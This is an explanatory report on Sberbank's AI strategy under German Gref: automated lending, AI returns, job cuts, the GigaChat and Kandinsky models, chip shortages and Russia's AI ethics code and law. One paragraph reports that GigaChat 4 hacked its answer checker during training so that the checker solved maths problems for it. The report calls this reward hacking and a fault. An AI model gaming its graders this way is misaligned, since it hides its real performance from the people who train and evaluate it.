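# German Gref on artificial intelligence: Sberbank's AI programme and his views on risk, regulation and competition

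## Gref and the plan to turn Sberbank into an AI company

German (also spelled Herman) Gref is the chief executive of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the country's most prominent corporate promoter of artificial intelligence. A lawyer by training, he was minister of economic development and trade under President Vladimir Putin from 2000 to 2007 and has run Sberbank since then. The Russian state owns a majority of the bank through the Finance Ministry. According to Gref's figures for 2025, reported by the state news agency TASS, the bank paid record dividends of 786.9 billion roubles, half of them to the treasury, and the national budget received over 1.3 trillion roubles (about $17 billion) from the bank once taxes were included.

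Sberbank is 185 years old and was the Soviet Union's savings bank for much of the last century. It now has 110.7 million retail customers and 3.5 million corporate ones in Russia and several other former Soviet republics, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026). Since 2020 the bank and its technology companies have shared the brand Sber, though the bank is still named Sberbank. Leaving "bank" out of the brand suits the company, which wants people to see it as a technology company with a banking licence, according to a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail in March 2024.

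Western governments made Sberbank one of the first targets of their sanctions in early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The bank left its European markets and its profit fell by 75% that year. Profit recovered to 1.49 trillion roubles in 2023, but the bank could no longer count on Western technology suppliers. By March 2024 Gref was saying that the bank had written its own operating system and was gradually replacing all its computers with ones of its own. Сбербанк's *Результаты работы Группы Сбер по МСФО за 1 квартал 2026 года* (2026), its results for the first quarter of 2026, reports that the bank's own software, Platform V, has fully replaced the foreign Pega Platform in assessing companies' credit risk.

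Gref promotes the plan mainly at AI Journey, the AI conference that Sberbank holds in Moscow every year, where he regularly appears alongside Putin. The three-day event, held partly online, brings together researchers, companies and government officials. The AI Alliance, an association of large Russian companies that promotes AI, supports the conference (Bacudo, 2026, *Sber plans three-day AI Journey conference in Moscow*). Sberbank also uses it to launch products. Before the 2026 conference, scheduled for 25 to 27 November, Gref promised "a whole range of fundamentally new products", as Карпенко (2026) reported in *Греф анонсировал технологический прорыв Сбербанка в 2027 году* for the state broadcaster's site Vesti.

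Generative AI produces text, images, video or code. Sber's generative models include the GigaChat language models and the Kandinsky image and video models. Older kinds of AI only score or classify, for instance by estimating how likely a borrower is to default. The distinction matters for Sberbank's finances because most of the money it makes from AI comes from the older kinds, while nearly all of its new AI spending goes to generative AI. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task of several steps by itself.

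### What the bank wants software to do

Sberbank says it began working on AI in 2012 and invested heavily in it from 2018 to 2022. It calls the stage that began in 2023 "AI as the basis for business". In practice, Gref wants software to make the bank's many small decisions, such as whether to lend, at what rate, whether a payment looks fraudulent, and which client should get which offer.

He put this most bluntly in a February 2026 speech, covered by Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026). Looking five years ahead, he saw no banking function that AI could not take over, and he corrected the word "automated" to "autonomized". "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he said. Two weeks later, presenting the annual results, he called the bank's business model "human-centric". The two statements are compatible if the humans are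 the customers, which seems to be his view. In November 2026 he said that the bank reveres only its clients and would calmly give up AI if it had to.

In December 2025, Gref said that Sberbank had hundreds of AI assistants at work in its key processes and over a thousand more in development (Interfax, *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions*, 2025). Some of them work in multi-agent systems, groups in which each assistant has its own role. One assistant drafts loan offers, and Gref said that 96% of the corporate clients who use the bank's loans had received an individual offer.

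### A loan decision without a loan officer

Suppose a small company asks for 10 million roubles. At any bank that lends by model, the software first collects what the bank can know about the applicant: the movements on its accounts, its credit history, its existing debts. A statistical model then turns these data into a probability of default, say 3% over the coming year. From that the software works out what the bank should expect to lose:

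expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed

If a company has a 3% chance of defaulting on a loan of 10 million roubles, and the bank would recover half the debt by selling collateral, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.5 × 10 million, or 150,000 roubles, which is 1.5% of the loan. The interest rate has to cover that 1.5% on top of the bank's cost of funds, running costs and a return on its capital. If the default probability is above the bank's limit, or no rate the company would accept covers the costs, the software rejects the application. Otherwise it makes an offer. Gref says a decision on a company now takes five to seven minutes on average.

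None of these steps requires generative AI. This kind of scoring is decades old, and the change at Sberbank is that people now review the results less often.

Gref has given several percentages for the share of loans decided by AI, but they don't all cover the same types of loan. The earliest is in Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*, where he said that the bank issued about 60% of all loans without human intervention and was aiming for 85% and eventually 100%. The report is dated 8 November without a year, almost certainly 2023, since it describes the stage that began in 2023 as the latest. In March 2024 the figure was 40%, but for corporate loans only; AI was by then deciding all consumer loans, mortgages and car loans. The two figures are consistent if Gref was counting by value. On the loan book at the end of 2025 (19.2 trillion roubles to individuals,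 31.2 trillion to companies), all lending to individuals plus 40% of lending to companies comes to 63% of the total.

Gref set targets for software to make 60% of corporate loan decisions by the end of 2024 and 80% by the end of 2026. In February 2026 he reported that it made 99.9% of all decisions on loans to individuals and an average of 75% on loans to companies, "with the exception of two products". That puts the bank roughly on schedule, but the excluded products may account for much of its corporate lending. Interfax did not name them. In 2023 Gref said the software did not yet handle project finance, meaning loans for a single large construction or industrial project. If project finance is still excluded, the 75% leaves out 14 trillion of the 31.2 trillion roubles that companies owed the bank at the end of 2025, and software decides well under half of corporate lending by value.

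There is less room for doubt about retail lending. Sberbank's share of Russian lending to individuals passed 50% in early 2026. If Gref's 99.9% figure is right, Sberbank's models now decide about half of all credit to Russian households.

Gref also claims that the software makes better lending decisions than people do. In the February speech he said its losses were 60% lower. This could well be true, but nobody outside the bank can tell from that figure, because it depends on which loans the software and people each handle. If easy loans lose 1% a year and hard ones 2.5%, no matter who decides, then software that handles only the easy ones will have losses 60% lower than people who handle the hard ones, even if it is no better at judging borrowers. Sberbank did start by giving the software the easy loans, which Gref called "plain vanilla" in 2023.

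A proper check would randomly split similar applications between loan officers and software, then compare losses on the two groups over the same years. Without such a test, the bank could publish losses by product and year of issue, separately for loans decided by officers and by software. It may be too late to compare loans to individuals, since software already decides 99.9% of them and there is hardly any manual lending left.

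The bank's overall credit losses are weak evidence for or against Gref's claim that it has "stopped losing large amounts of money". In Сбербанк's *Обобщенная консолидированная финансовая отчетность*, its summary accounts for 2025, the charge for credit losses rose 46%, from 442.8 billion to 646.6 billion roubles, while lending grew by about 9%. That counts against the claim, but 2025 was a bad year for lenders in Russia. Interest rates were very high, and economic growth fell from 4.9% to 1%, by the figures Gref gave analysts in Interfax's *Sberbank awaits faster move towards 12% key rate* (2026). Loan officers might have lost even more under those conditions.

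### The money

Sberbank makes its own yearly estimate of its total gains from AI, which it calls the economic effect and this report calls the AI effect. Gref has listed its components as extra revenue from individualised offers, better pricing, lower credit losses and lower costs. The figures below are in billions of roubles. The investment figures come from Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025), and the split between generative and other AI comes from TASS's *Sber plans to earn $5.7 bln with AI use in 2025* (2025).

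| Year | Investment in AI | AI effect | Of which generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | just over 100 | 440 | 10 |
| 2025 | 150 | 450 (plan) | 50 (plan) |
| 2026 | 350 (plan) | 550 (forecast) | – |

The investment column adds up to the 600 billion roubles that Gref said the bank would invest "within three years", so his three years are 2024 to 2026, the period covered by the bank's strategy. But a few weeks later his chief financial officer, Taras Skvortsov, described the period as the next three years including 2026. The two men agree on the amount for 2026, which Skvortsov put at about 10% of operating income for 2025, or 349 billion roubles.

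Interfax also reported Gref as saying in November 2025 that AI would bring in 1.4 trillion roubles "in 2024 and 2025". That cannot be right, because by his own figures the effect for 2024 and the plan for 2025 add up to 890 billion. The total reaches 1.44 trillion only with the 550 billion forecast for 2026, so either Gref or the reporter left out that year.

Quartr's *Sberbank of Russia (SBER) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) puts the actual effect for 2025 at more than 450 billion roubles, so the bank met its plan. For 2026 there is only a running total. At an investor day on 12 November, Gref said that the bank had earned about 1.5 trillion roubles from AI over the past three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). Subtracting the 2024 and 2025 figures leaves some 600 billion for 2026, a little above the forecast, but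 the difference is unreliable because the total is rounded and seven weeks of the year remained.

Over three years the bank puts in 600 billion and gets back around 1.5 trillion, but the investment and the return largely involve different kinds of AI. Gref said that practically all of the investment goes to generative AI, while the return comes from "artificial intelligence as a whole". Generative AI brought in 10 billion of the 440 billion return in 2024, and was to bring in 50 billion in 2025, a third of that year's investment. The rest of the return comes from scoring, pricing and fraud detection, much of which the bank built years earlier. The gain from this older AI was set to fall from 430 billion in 2024 to a planned 400 billion in 2025.

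In December 2024 Gref expected generative AI to start paying off within two to three years and said "we'll start monetizing this in 2026-2027". In June 2025 he said he hoped it would one day provide all of the bank's revenue. In November 2026 he said that it had not yet paid off for Sberbank or any other company in the world that builds it, and that having started with AI so long ago had saved the bank. He still called the bank's AI spending as a whole fully recoverable.

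Sberbank's AI returns are shrinking relative to its investment. The AI effect was about four times the year's investment in 2024 and three times in 2025, and the plans for 2026 put it at about 1.6 times. *Sberbank CEO tells Putin of huge returns on its AI investments*, by Soldatkin and Marrow for Reuters, reports that at an earlier Kremlin meeting Gref gave Putin a ratio of three, or $3 billion back for $1 billion a year invested. Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026) reports that he told investors he expects the decline to continue from 2027 to 2029 because costs will grow faster than returns. He argues that the bank cannot carry out its strategy without the spending. He also cited the head of Google as saying that investing too little would cost far more than investing too much, and added only that "we have the same feeling". Google's argument is reasonable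 for Google, but it needs further support when applied to a bank that sells mostly to Russian customers.

Sberbank's strategy for 2027 to 2029 makes AI its main emphasis, but the bank no longer discloses how much more it will spend, as the business daily Коммерсантъ pointed out in the headline *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026). Gref said the bank would invest in its own data centres and might buy companies in that market. The target for return on equity, which is profit as a share of shareholders' capital, drops from at least 22% to at least 21%. Gref also promised to get rid of business lines that will not make a profit in the medium term, except those he considers strategic. In the first nine months of 2026, Sberbank's non-core businesses took in 419 billion roubles and cost almost 536 billion to run.

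The AI effect is hard to verify because it is an estimate of how much worse off Sberbank would be without AI, and no such bank exists for comparison. The bank's income statement has no separate line for AI. In March 2024 Sberbank expected about 800 billion roubles from AI over the three years to 2026, and it now reports nearly twice that. The software may have done far better than planned, or the bank may now count more things as the work of AI. There is no way to know without a published method.

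Even if Sberbank's estimate of the financial effect of AI is accurate, it gives limited support to Gref's claim in February 2026 that AI is "a key driver of our growth". Net profit grew by 126 billion roubles in 2025, while the estimated AI effect rose from 440 billion to more than 450 billion. Unless the latest figure is well above 450 billion, AI accounts for a good part of the bank's profit but very little of the increase. Net interest income, the difference between what the bank earns on loans and what it pays depositors, rose by 556 billion.

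### Cutting staff

In November 2025, on stage at AI Journey, Putin asked Gref whether Sberbank planned to invest in satellites. Gref replied that AI, "an extremely expensive toy", left little room for anything else. Putin suggested using AI to find savings. Gref said the bank was already using a multi-agent AI system to help cut "20% of the staff we analyzed and identified as inefficient", and would finish by 1 January. Putin objected to the wording, saying "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly," as The Moscow Times reported in *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025* (2025).

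Gref's 20% could mean a fifth of the whole workforce, as the newspaper took it, or equally a fifth of the employees whom the system analysed. He did not say how many those were. The headcount makes the second reading more likely. Sberbank had 308,092 full-time employees at the end of 2024 and 294,578 on 30 September 2025, a drop of 4.4%. For the drop to reach 20% by New Year, the bank would have had to dismiss another 48,000 people in three months, which would have been hard to miss at the country's largest bank.

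It is unclear whether the bank finished even the smaller cut on time. Its staff and administrative costs rose by 16% in 2025, to 1.24 trillion roubles, and operating costs rose at about the same pace in the first quarter of 2026. Sberbank attributed the first-quarter rise mostly to marketing and the amortisation of intangible assets, which normally include software. These totals combine wages with other overheads, so the workforce may have shrunk, but AI has not made the bank cheaper to run so far.

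### From the bank to the economy

Gref's claims became broader in the autumn of 2026. "Banking will not live long in its classical form," he said in late September, as quoted in RT на русском's *Греф заявил, что на смену классическому банкингу придёт ИИ* (2026). He expected that either only the central bank would survive, with AI and the digital rouble (an electronic currency that people hold directly with the central bank), or only the commercial banks would survive, with AI and no central bank. He gave no date. The first outcome at least makes some sense, since a commercial bank loses much of its purpose if people keep their money at the central bank and software hands out the loans.

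At a Sber conference on 4 December, Gref said that 2026 had been a difficult year, that the economy was cooling, and that the old model of growth no longer worked because Russia was short of resources. He said the only solution was to raise productivity by working "not more, but smarter", mainly with the help of AI (Мулько, 2026, *Греф рассказал, что может повысить производительность труда в России*). Sberbank sells AI to other companies, so he was also promoting its products, but a country with no spare workers does have few other ways to grow.

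Gref's own figures are more modest than the rhetoric. In July he said that AI could raise the productivity of Russian companies by 11 to 22% (ПРАЙМ, *Греф рассказал, как ИИ может повысить производительность компаний*, 2026). In a September interview he estimated that it would add up to 1% to GDP in the years to 2030 and about half a percent a year after that (Ананьева, *Греф*, 2026). He also predicted "explosive growth" within three or four years and said that people needed to be prepared for it. At half a percent a year, AI would not add 11% to Russian GDP, matching the lower of his productivity figures, until about 2050.

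## GigaChat, Kandinsky and competition with the United States and China

Sberbank builds its own AI models and spends nearly all of its new AI money on generative AI. It launched GigaChat in April 2023 as a Russian alternative to ChatGPT, according to LLM Reference's *Gigachat (Sberbank)*. It presented the newest version, GigaChat 4, at AI Journey on 26 November 2026. The newest Kandinsky, version 6.5, came out the same day.

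### How GigaChat works

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An ordinary network uses all its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, to compute every token. GigaChat has a mixture-of-experts design, which leaves most of the network idle for each token. In each specialised layer of GigaChat 4, a small component called a router scores 256 blocks of parameters, called "experts", and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. One additional expert processes every token, and the layer combines the nine outputs. The router may choose a different eight for the next token. According to Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, the model has 708 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token.

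Computing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition:

all parameters in use: 2 × 708 billion = 1,416 billion operations per token

GigaChat 4: 2 × 41 billion = 82 billion operations per token

The design cuts the computation about 17-fold. It saves no memory, because the router may select any expert at any moment, so all 708 billion parameters have to be loaded. At one byte each, they take up 708 gigabytes. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips holds 640 gigabytes, so Sber suggests using two.

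### Borrowed design, own training

Much of GigaChat's design comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes its methods. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the GigaChat team, describes a first set of open models with 20 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of them active. The team followed DeepSeek's layout of "experts", parts of the network only some of which run at a time. On the same data, the GigaChat model trained twice as fast as conventional models such as Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and answered with 40% less delay.

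The next generation, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, was 35 times larger, with 702 billion parameters. Sber describes it as "inspired by DeepSeek V3". The two models share three main components: the mixture of experts, a way of compressing the model's working memory of the text, and the prediction of several tokens at once.

GigaChat 4 changes the attention layers, which relate each token to the text before it. *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 48 of them use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size, and 16 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which goes back to the most relevant passages of the text itself. Together they let the model take in about a million tokens, or 2,000 to 2,500 pages. Sber's press release, reproduced in Pskov Information Agency's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026), calls this architecture the company's own. This is an exaggeration,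 because researchers at MIT and Nvidia published Gated DeltaNet, DeepSeek published the sparse attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next model of 2025 had already combined Gated DeltaNet with another kind of attention in the same three-to-one ratio.

Borrowing published designs is normal in the field, and DeepSeek does it too. Sber has a better claim to independence in training, which is the expensive part. It says it trained both the 20-billion-parameter models and GigaChat 3 from scratch, starting with random parameter values instead of another company's finished model. With GigaChat 4 it also published snapshots taken during training, which are good evidence of training from scratch because a company that had only modified a foreign model would struggle to produce them.

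The 2025 GigaChat models were trained on 4.4 trillion tokens of web text, of which 64% were English and 26% Russian, with Portuguese and Arabic making up nearly all the rest. The team added 630 billion tokens from books, academic articles and reference works, 230 billion of program code, and 9 billion of software-generated text, mostly mathematics and programming problems. Because good code was scarce, the team repeated it more than five times on average during training. For GigaChat 4, Sber raised the planned amount of training text from about 11 trillion tokens to 20 trillion and drew on more languages, including several of Russia's minority languages.

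Sber has become more open with its best models. In 2025 it released the small ones for free but not the stronger Pro and Max versions. The GigaChat 4 flagship is free for anyone to download, alter and sell under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. A smaller GigaChat 4 with 37 billion parameters has a stricter licence that limits free use to individuals and non-commercial purposes.

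In its press release, Sber also lists an incident from training among GigaChat 4's capabilities, alongside porting Mario to the Mac. The model hacked the system that checked its answers, so that the checker solved mathematics problems for it instead of grading them. AI researchers call this reward hacking and usually consider it a fault, because the model learns to score well without doing the work.

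### How Kandinsky makes a picture

Kandinsky 2.0, released in November 2022, was the first diffusion model in the Kandinsky family. Developers train such a model by adding different amounts of random noise to millions of captioned pictures and having the network predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and a user's text, then repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts until a clean picture is left.

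*Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) introduced six models and switched the family to a close relative of this method, flow matching. Here the training mixture is a straight line from noise to image:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × image, with t running from 0 to 1

The network learns to predict the direction of that line, which is image minus noise. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in the image and −0.4 in the noise, the direction is 1.2. Halfway along the line, at t = 0.5, the pixel is at 0.2, and adding half of 1.2 gives 0.8, its brightness in the image. When the network generates a new picture, there is no finished image to calculate the direction from. Its first predictions are an average of all the pictures that would fit the text, and they sharpen as one picture takes shape, so the software moves in many small steps. For video, it processes the frames together, which keeps an object looking the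 same as it moves.

Flow matching also comes from published research outside Russia. Sber has contributed more through scale and aesthetic choices. For Kandinsky 4.1, in June 2025, it had artists choose the images for the last stage of training. Vedomosti's *«Сбер» представил новые модели GigaChat и Kandinsky* (2026) reports the release of version 6.5.

### Test results

In early 2025 GigaChat was close to good foreign models on Russian-language tests. On MERA, a set of such tests hosted on the AI Alliance's website, GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.670. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.682, DeepSeek V3 0.677 and OpenAI's GPT-4o 0.642. People scored 0.852.

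SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, measures what share of real faults in open-source software a model can fix. *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's model card for its July 2026 flagship, gives scores of 42.6% for the new model, 8.6% for the previous version and 44.8% for DeepSeek V3.2. Across all 15 tests on the card, the new GigaChat averaged 60.1 and DeepSeek 61.0.

GigaChat 4 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified in November. When Sber announced it, the company reported 64.7% for its predecessor, GigaChat 3.5, about 22 points above the 42.6% on the July model card. Sber may have tested the version of GigaChat 3.5 that reasons before answering, or used different software around the model. Small leads on this test mean little when scores published under the same model name differ this much.

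Sber compared GigaChat 4 with open models from China and from the French company Mistral. GLM-5.3 is from the Chinese company Z.ai and Qwen 3.5 is from Alibaba. The first two rows show Sber's own composite scores, and the others show percentages.

| Test | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek V4.1 | GLM-5.3 | Qwen 3.5 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation in Russian | 86 | – | 73 | 82 | – |
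| General tasks | 87 | 87 | 82 | 82 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at a command line) | 71.3 | 61.8 | 71.7 | – | 77.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard academic questions) | 23.9 | 43.4 | – | – | – |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 35.4 | 74.3 | – | – | – |

GigaChat leads in Russian conversation and is competitive in general and command-line tasks. On the hardest academic questions and long software tasks, it gets about half of DeepSeek's score. The DeepSeek model in the last row is a Flash version, from the company's lighter line. The earlier V4 Flash had 284 billion parameters, well under half of GigaChat's total. Sber left out all American models, as well as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which Faisal places at the very top of the open models.

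### Gref's account of the race

Gref gave his fullest account of the AI race on 5 June 2026, at Sber's business breakfast during the St Petersburg International Economic Forum. "We are definitely among the five countries that belong to this club," he said, according to TASS, citing Russia's national models and the teams able to build them. He expected the gap with other countries to narrow.

He also estimated that Russia was six to eight months behind China, a figure TASS left out of its summary. *Herman Gref on AI development gap*, a page on CEOInterviews, which compiles executives' recorded statements, quotes the estimate in Russian from a video of the breakfast. He said the gap was not critical and blamed it mainly on a shortage of computing capacity. According to the site's summary, he called the United States the absolute leader, said China was about half a year behind it in development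 but ahead in putting AI to use, and compared the race to the Manhattan Project. Adding the two gaps puts Russia 12 to 14 months behind the United States.

Sber's own tests fit the figure for China quite well. DeepSeek V3.2 came out in December 2025, and GigaChat 3.5 Ultra roughly matched its average score in July 2026, seven months later. The figure for the United States is also roughly right on at least one hard test. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, and GigaChat 4 scored 24% fifteen months later, although the two companies may not have run the test in the same way.

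Other comparisons suggest a wider gap. In September 2026, *Российский ответ на DeepSeek R1 и OpenAI o4-mini* (Dexter, 2026) presented the reasoning version of GigaChat 3.5 as Russia's answer to DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI o4-mini, which were by then 20 and 17 months old. DeepSeek's lead on long software tasks also looks like more than half a year's work, and companies now have strong demand for AI agents that can do such tasks. Six to eight months is a fair estimate of the average gap across many tests, but it is probably too low for the abilities that matter most commercially.

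Whether Russia is in the top five depends on the measure. Gref has a case if the measure is having a company that has trained a 700-billion-parameter model from scratch, because few countries have one. Broader rankings put Russia much lower. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which covers investment, innovation and implementation, ranked it 31st of 83 countries in 2024, behind India and Brazil. The economist Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, calls GigaChat a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector. He wrote that in July, before GigaChat 4, but a better model does not by itself win customers abroad.

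### Chips

The United States and its allies cut off sales of advanced chips to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Russian factories cannot make anything comparable. Russian companies are left with the chips they had already bought, those that middlemen bring in through third countries, and what they can get from China.

A rough calculation shows where the shortage hurts. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text, so for GigaChat 4:

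6 × 41 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations

If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the main training run would take about five months on 1,000 of them, or about one month on 5,000. A rich bank could obtain that many chips even under sanctions. But a laboratory also needs chips for earlier experiments, for the millions of practice tasks that teach a model to work as an agent, and for serving customers. A company short of chips does less of this. GigaChat's weakness on long software tasks is what one would expect from too little practice, which supports Gref's explanation.

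This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek also works under American export controls and is still well ahead. Kiselev points to the emigration of specialists since the war began, weak property rights, and spending on research that has barely changed as a share of GDP since 2010. One of his examples is Nebius, which was set up by the founder of the Russian internet company Yandex. It is based in the Netherlands and has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

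In May 2026 Gref held talks on buying Chinese chips. Chinese developers want the same chips, so supply would be tight. Sber would also have to adapt its software, because its published set-up for GigaChat 4 runs on Nvidia hardware. A deal would ease Russia's chip shortage but make its AI depend on China's export policy.

### The argument for sovereign models

A sovereign model is generally understood as one that a country can build and run without foreign control, and Law 243-FZ, Russia's new law on AI, also gives the word "sovereign" a legal meaning. The argument for having such a model starts from the danger of dependence, which Sberbank experienced in 2022 when its Western suppliers left. The concern now extends to China. In July 2026, Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy and the chairman of the AI Alliance's supervisory board, commented on the risk of losing access to advanced Chinese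 models. The Artificial Intelligence Alliance's *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions* (2026) presents a sovereign set of AI technologies as the strategic response.

Depending on foreign models is a real danger when they run on a foreign company's servers, because the company can shut off access overnight. The danger is much smaller with open models, because a Russian company that has downloaded DeepSeek's weights can keep running them whatever the Chinese government decides. It could lose access to the next version, which matters because models now become outdated quickly, but Russia would have time to react.

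The argument also depends on Russia being able to build its own models. Gref told the St Petersburg forum that the country has all the resources it needs, "first and foremost intellectual resources". GigaChat 4 is decent evidence for this. Training its own models gives Sber some useful independence, but less than the word "sovereign" suggests, because it built GigaChat 4 from published Chinese and American methods and for American chips. If DeepSeek stopped publishing, Sber would have to invent more of the next design itself, and it has not yet shown that it can do so at the same speed.

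Finally, the domestic model has to be good enough. GigaChat already is for answering Russian customers, according to Sber's figures. But a Russian company that had to use it instead of DeepSeek for software development would lose a lot of productivity, which Gref wants AI to raise.

Andrei Kostin, who heads VTB, another large state-controlled bank, draws a different conclusion. He says Russia lags far behind and should build on global developments. One way to do this is to train a foreign open model further on Russian text, which costs a small fraction of training from scratch. *GigaChat Family* reports a result that supports Kostin's view. RuadaptQwen2.5-7B, a Russian adaptation of an Alibaba model, scored 0.536 on MERA, while Sber's open 20-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, scored 0.512. Sber's model uses fewer parameters per token and is cheaper to run,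 but adapting a foreign model still looks like better value for most companies. The main argument for Sber's approach is that Russia should keep the ability to train large models as insurance, and one or two companies are enough for that.

### The offer to developing countries

Russia is also marketing "sovereign AI" to countries of the Global South that worry about privacy and the content of Western models, a Sberbank executive told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya (2026) in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. The offer makes sense for a government that distrusts American companies and cannot afford to train its own model. But a country that relies on Sberbank for updates still depends on a foreign supplier, and Sberbank is under American blocking sanctions, which could deter any bank or ministry that does business in dollars. Chinese developers give away strong models that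 do not carry this sanctions risk.

Hardware is another obstacle. The free flagship model needs 16 H100 GPUs. The 37-billion-parameter version needs only one, which suits a country with few data centres much better, but its licence covers only individuals and non-commercial use. A ministry or local company would have to negotiate separate terms with Sber.

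## The AI Alliance, its code of ethics and Russia's law on AI

The rules for Russian companies that use AI vary widely in how binding they are. Signing the code of ethics is voluntary. Regulators also publish guidance, which is not legally binding, but a bank will seldom ignore it because the regulator that wrote it also supervises the bank. The Bank of Russia's *AI in finance* (2026) reports that the central bank settled on this "soft regulation" for AI in finance in May 2026. Only a law gives customers grounds to sue, and Russia's first law devoted to AI, Law 243-FZ, passed in July 2026, gives them very little.

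### The AI Alliance

Sberbank founded the AI Alliance in November 2019 with the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (now VK), the mobile operator MTS, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the state-owned Russian Direct Investment Fund. Other large companies joined later. The Alliance writes codes and standards, lobbies for easier exports of AI and commissions training. Federal and regional government officials have taken its AI course for executives, according to HSE University in Moscow, which developed the course.

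The Alliance also helps to write public policy. Neznamov, Chache and Churilova (2025), who all work for Sberbank, describe in *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?* how an association of AI companies, evidently the Alliance, drafted a new version of the government's plan for regulating AI up to 2030.

Gref's deputy Vedyakhin, who chairs the Alliance's supervisory board, usually speaks for it, while Gref's influence is less formal. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that "the work should continue; this is the progress of humankind", but added that regulation would definitely be needed. According to TASS's *AI’s growth unstoppable, needs regulation — Kremlin*, he also said that a group including Gref and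 Kirill Dmitriev, the head of the state investment fund, was dealing with AI development in Russia. The Kremlin was therefore relying on the head of the country's largest corporate AI programme to help steer national AI development.

### The code of ethics

The idea for the code came from Putin, who suggested at AI Journey in 2019 that companies draw up moral rules for dealings between people and AI (TASS, *Putin suggests drafting moral standards for human interaction with artificial intelligence*). In December 2020 he asked the industry for a code, according to HSE University. The Alliance wrote it with help from the government's Analytical Center, the economics ministry and academics. Sberbank, Yandex, VK and others signed it in October 2021.

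The code's Russian text broadly defines the "AI actors" it addresses. They include developers, their customers, data suppliers, operators and the officials who write AI regulations, as well as foreigners whose systems affect people in Russia. Nobody has to follow the code unless they sign it. It covers only civilian systems, so a signatory can build weapons software without breaching it.

The code's main principle is that human rights and freedoms come first. Signatories should assess risks, protect personal data, use a system only for its stated purpose and give honest information about what it can do. Many of the more demanding provisions are only recommendations. For example, the code recommends that developers work together to detect attempts to build "strong" AI, meaning AI with general abilities, and to prevent the threats it could pose. It also says the use of such AI should be under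 state control.

Under the code, a human must always be responsible for what an AI system does. "Human" includes companies, and the code leaves the question of which person or company is liable to existing law. The rule stops a bank from blaming its software, but it creates no new legal claim for people the software has harmed.

Each signatory is supposed to appoint an ethics officer within two months. A commission keeps the public register of signatories and answers complaints, and the Alliance provides its secretariat. Andrey Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank and the first author of the 2025 paper, chairs the commission and belongs to the working group that assesses whether signatories comply. The code contains no fine for a breach and no procedure for expelling a signatory. The closest it comes to a sanction is a clause saying that the authorities may consider compliance when they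 give out support.

Signing is therefore easy. The AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* had 1,294 signatories in April 2026, according to the code's website. About a third (423 organisations) joined at a single technology congress. Although the total is a good measure of the Alliance's reach, it is weak evidence of how companies behave.

### A refused loan

Suppose Sberbank's software refuses a 62-year-old woman a consumer loan. The software has learned from past loans that older borrowers default more often, though nobody at the bank programmed it to penalise older applicants.

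Sberbank has signed the code and operates the system, so the code applies. It recommends that the bank tell her she is dealing with AI if the matter affects her rights or a critical area of her life, which credit arguably does. It also recommends that the bank let an employee overturn the decision "where this is reasonably applicable". The code gives her no right to an explanation.

If she suspects age discrimination, the code's wording gives her little support, because it only requires signatories to make sure that their algorithms do not cause *intentional* discrimination, and in this case nobody intended it. It advises them to use methods that would detect the unintentional kind, but does not require it. The code also exempts rules that treat groups of users differently, as long as the company declares them openly. She can complain to the commission, which promises a reply, but a Sberbank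 executive chairs it and it cannot make the bank reconsider.

An older law gives an applicant more protection. Article 16 of the 2006 law on personal data forbids decisions that affect a person's rights or legitimate interests if they rest solely on automated processing, unless the person has agreed in writing. The law firm BGP Litigation, in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), considers such consent almost impossible to obtain where AI is involved. That seems too strong for a bank, which can include the consent in its application form. Even with consent, the bank must explain how it makes the decision and consider the applicant's objection within 30 days. Companies cannot use Article 16, because the law protects only the data of individuals.

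### "Controlled autonomy"

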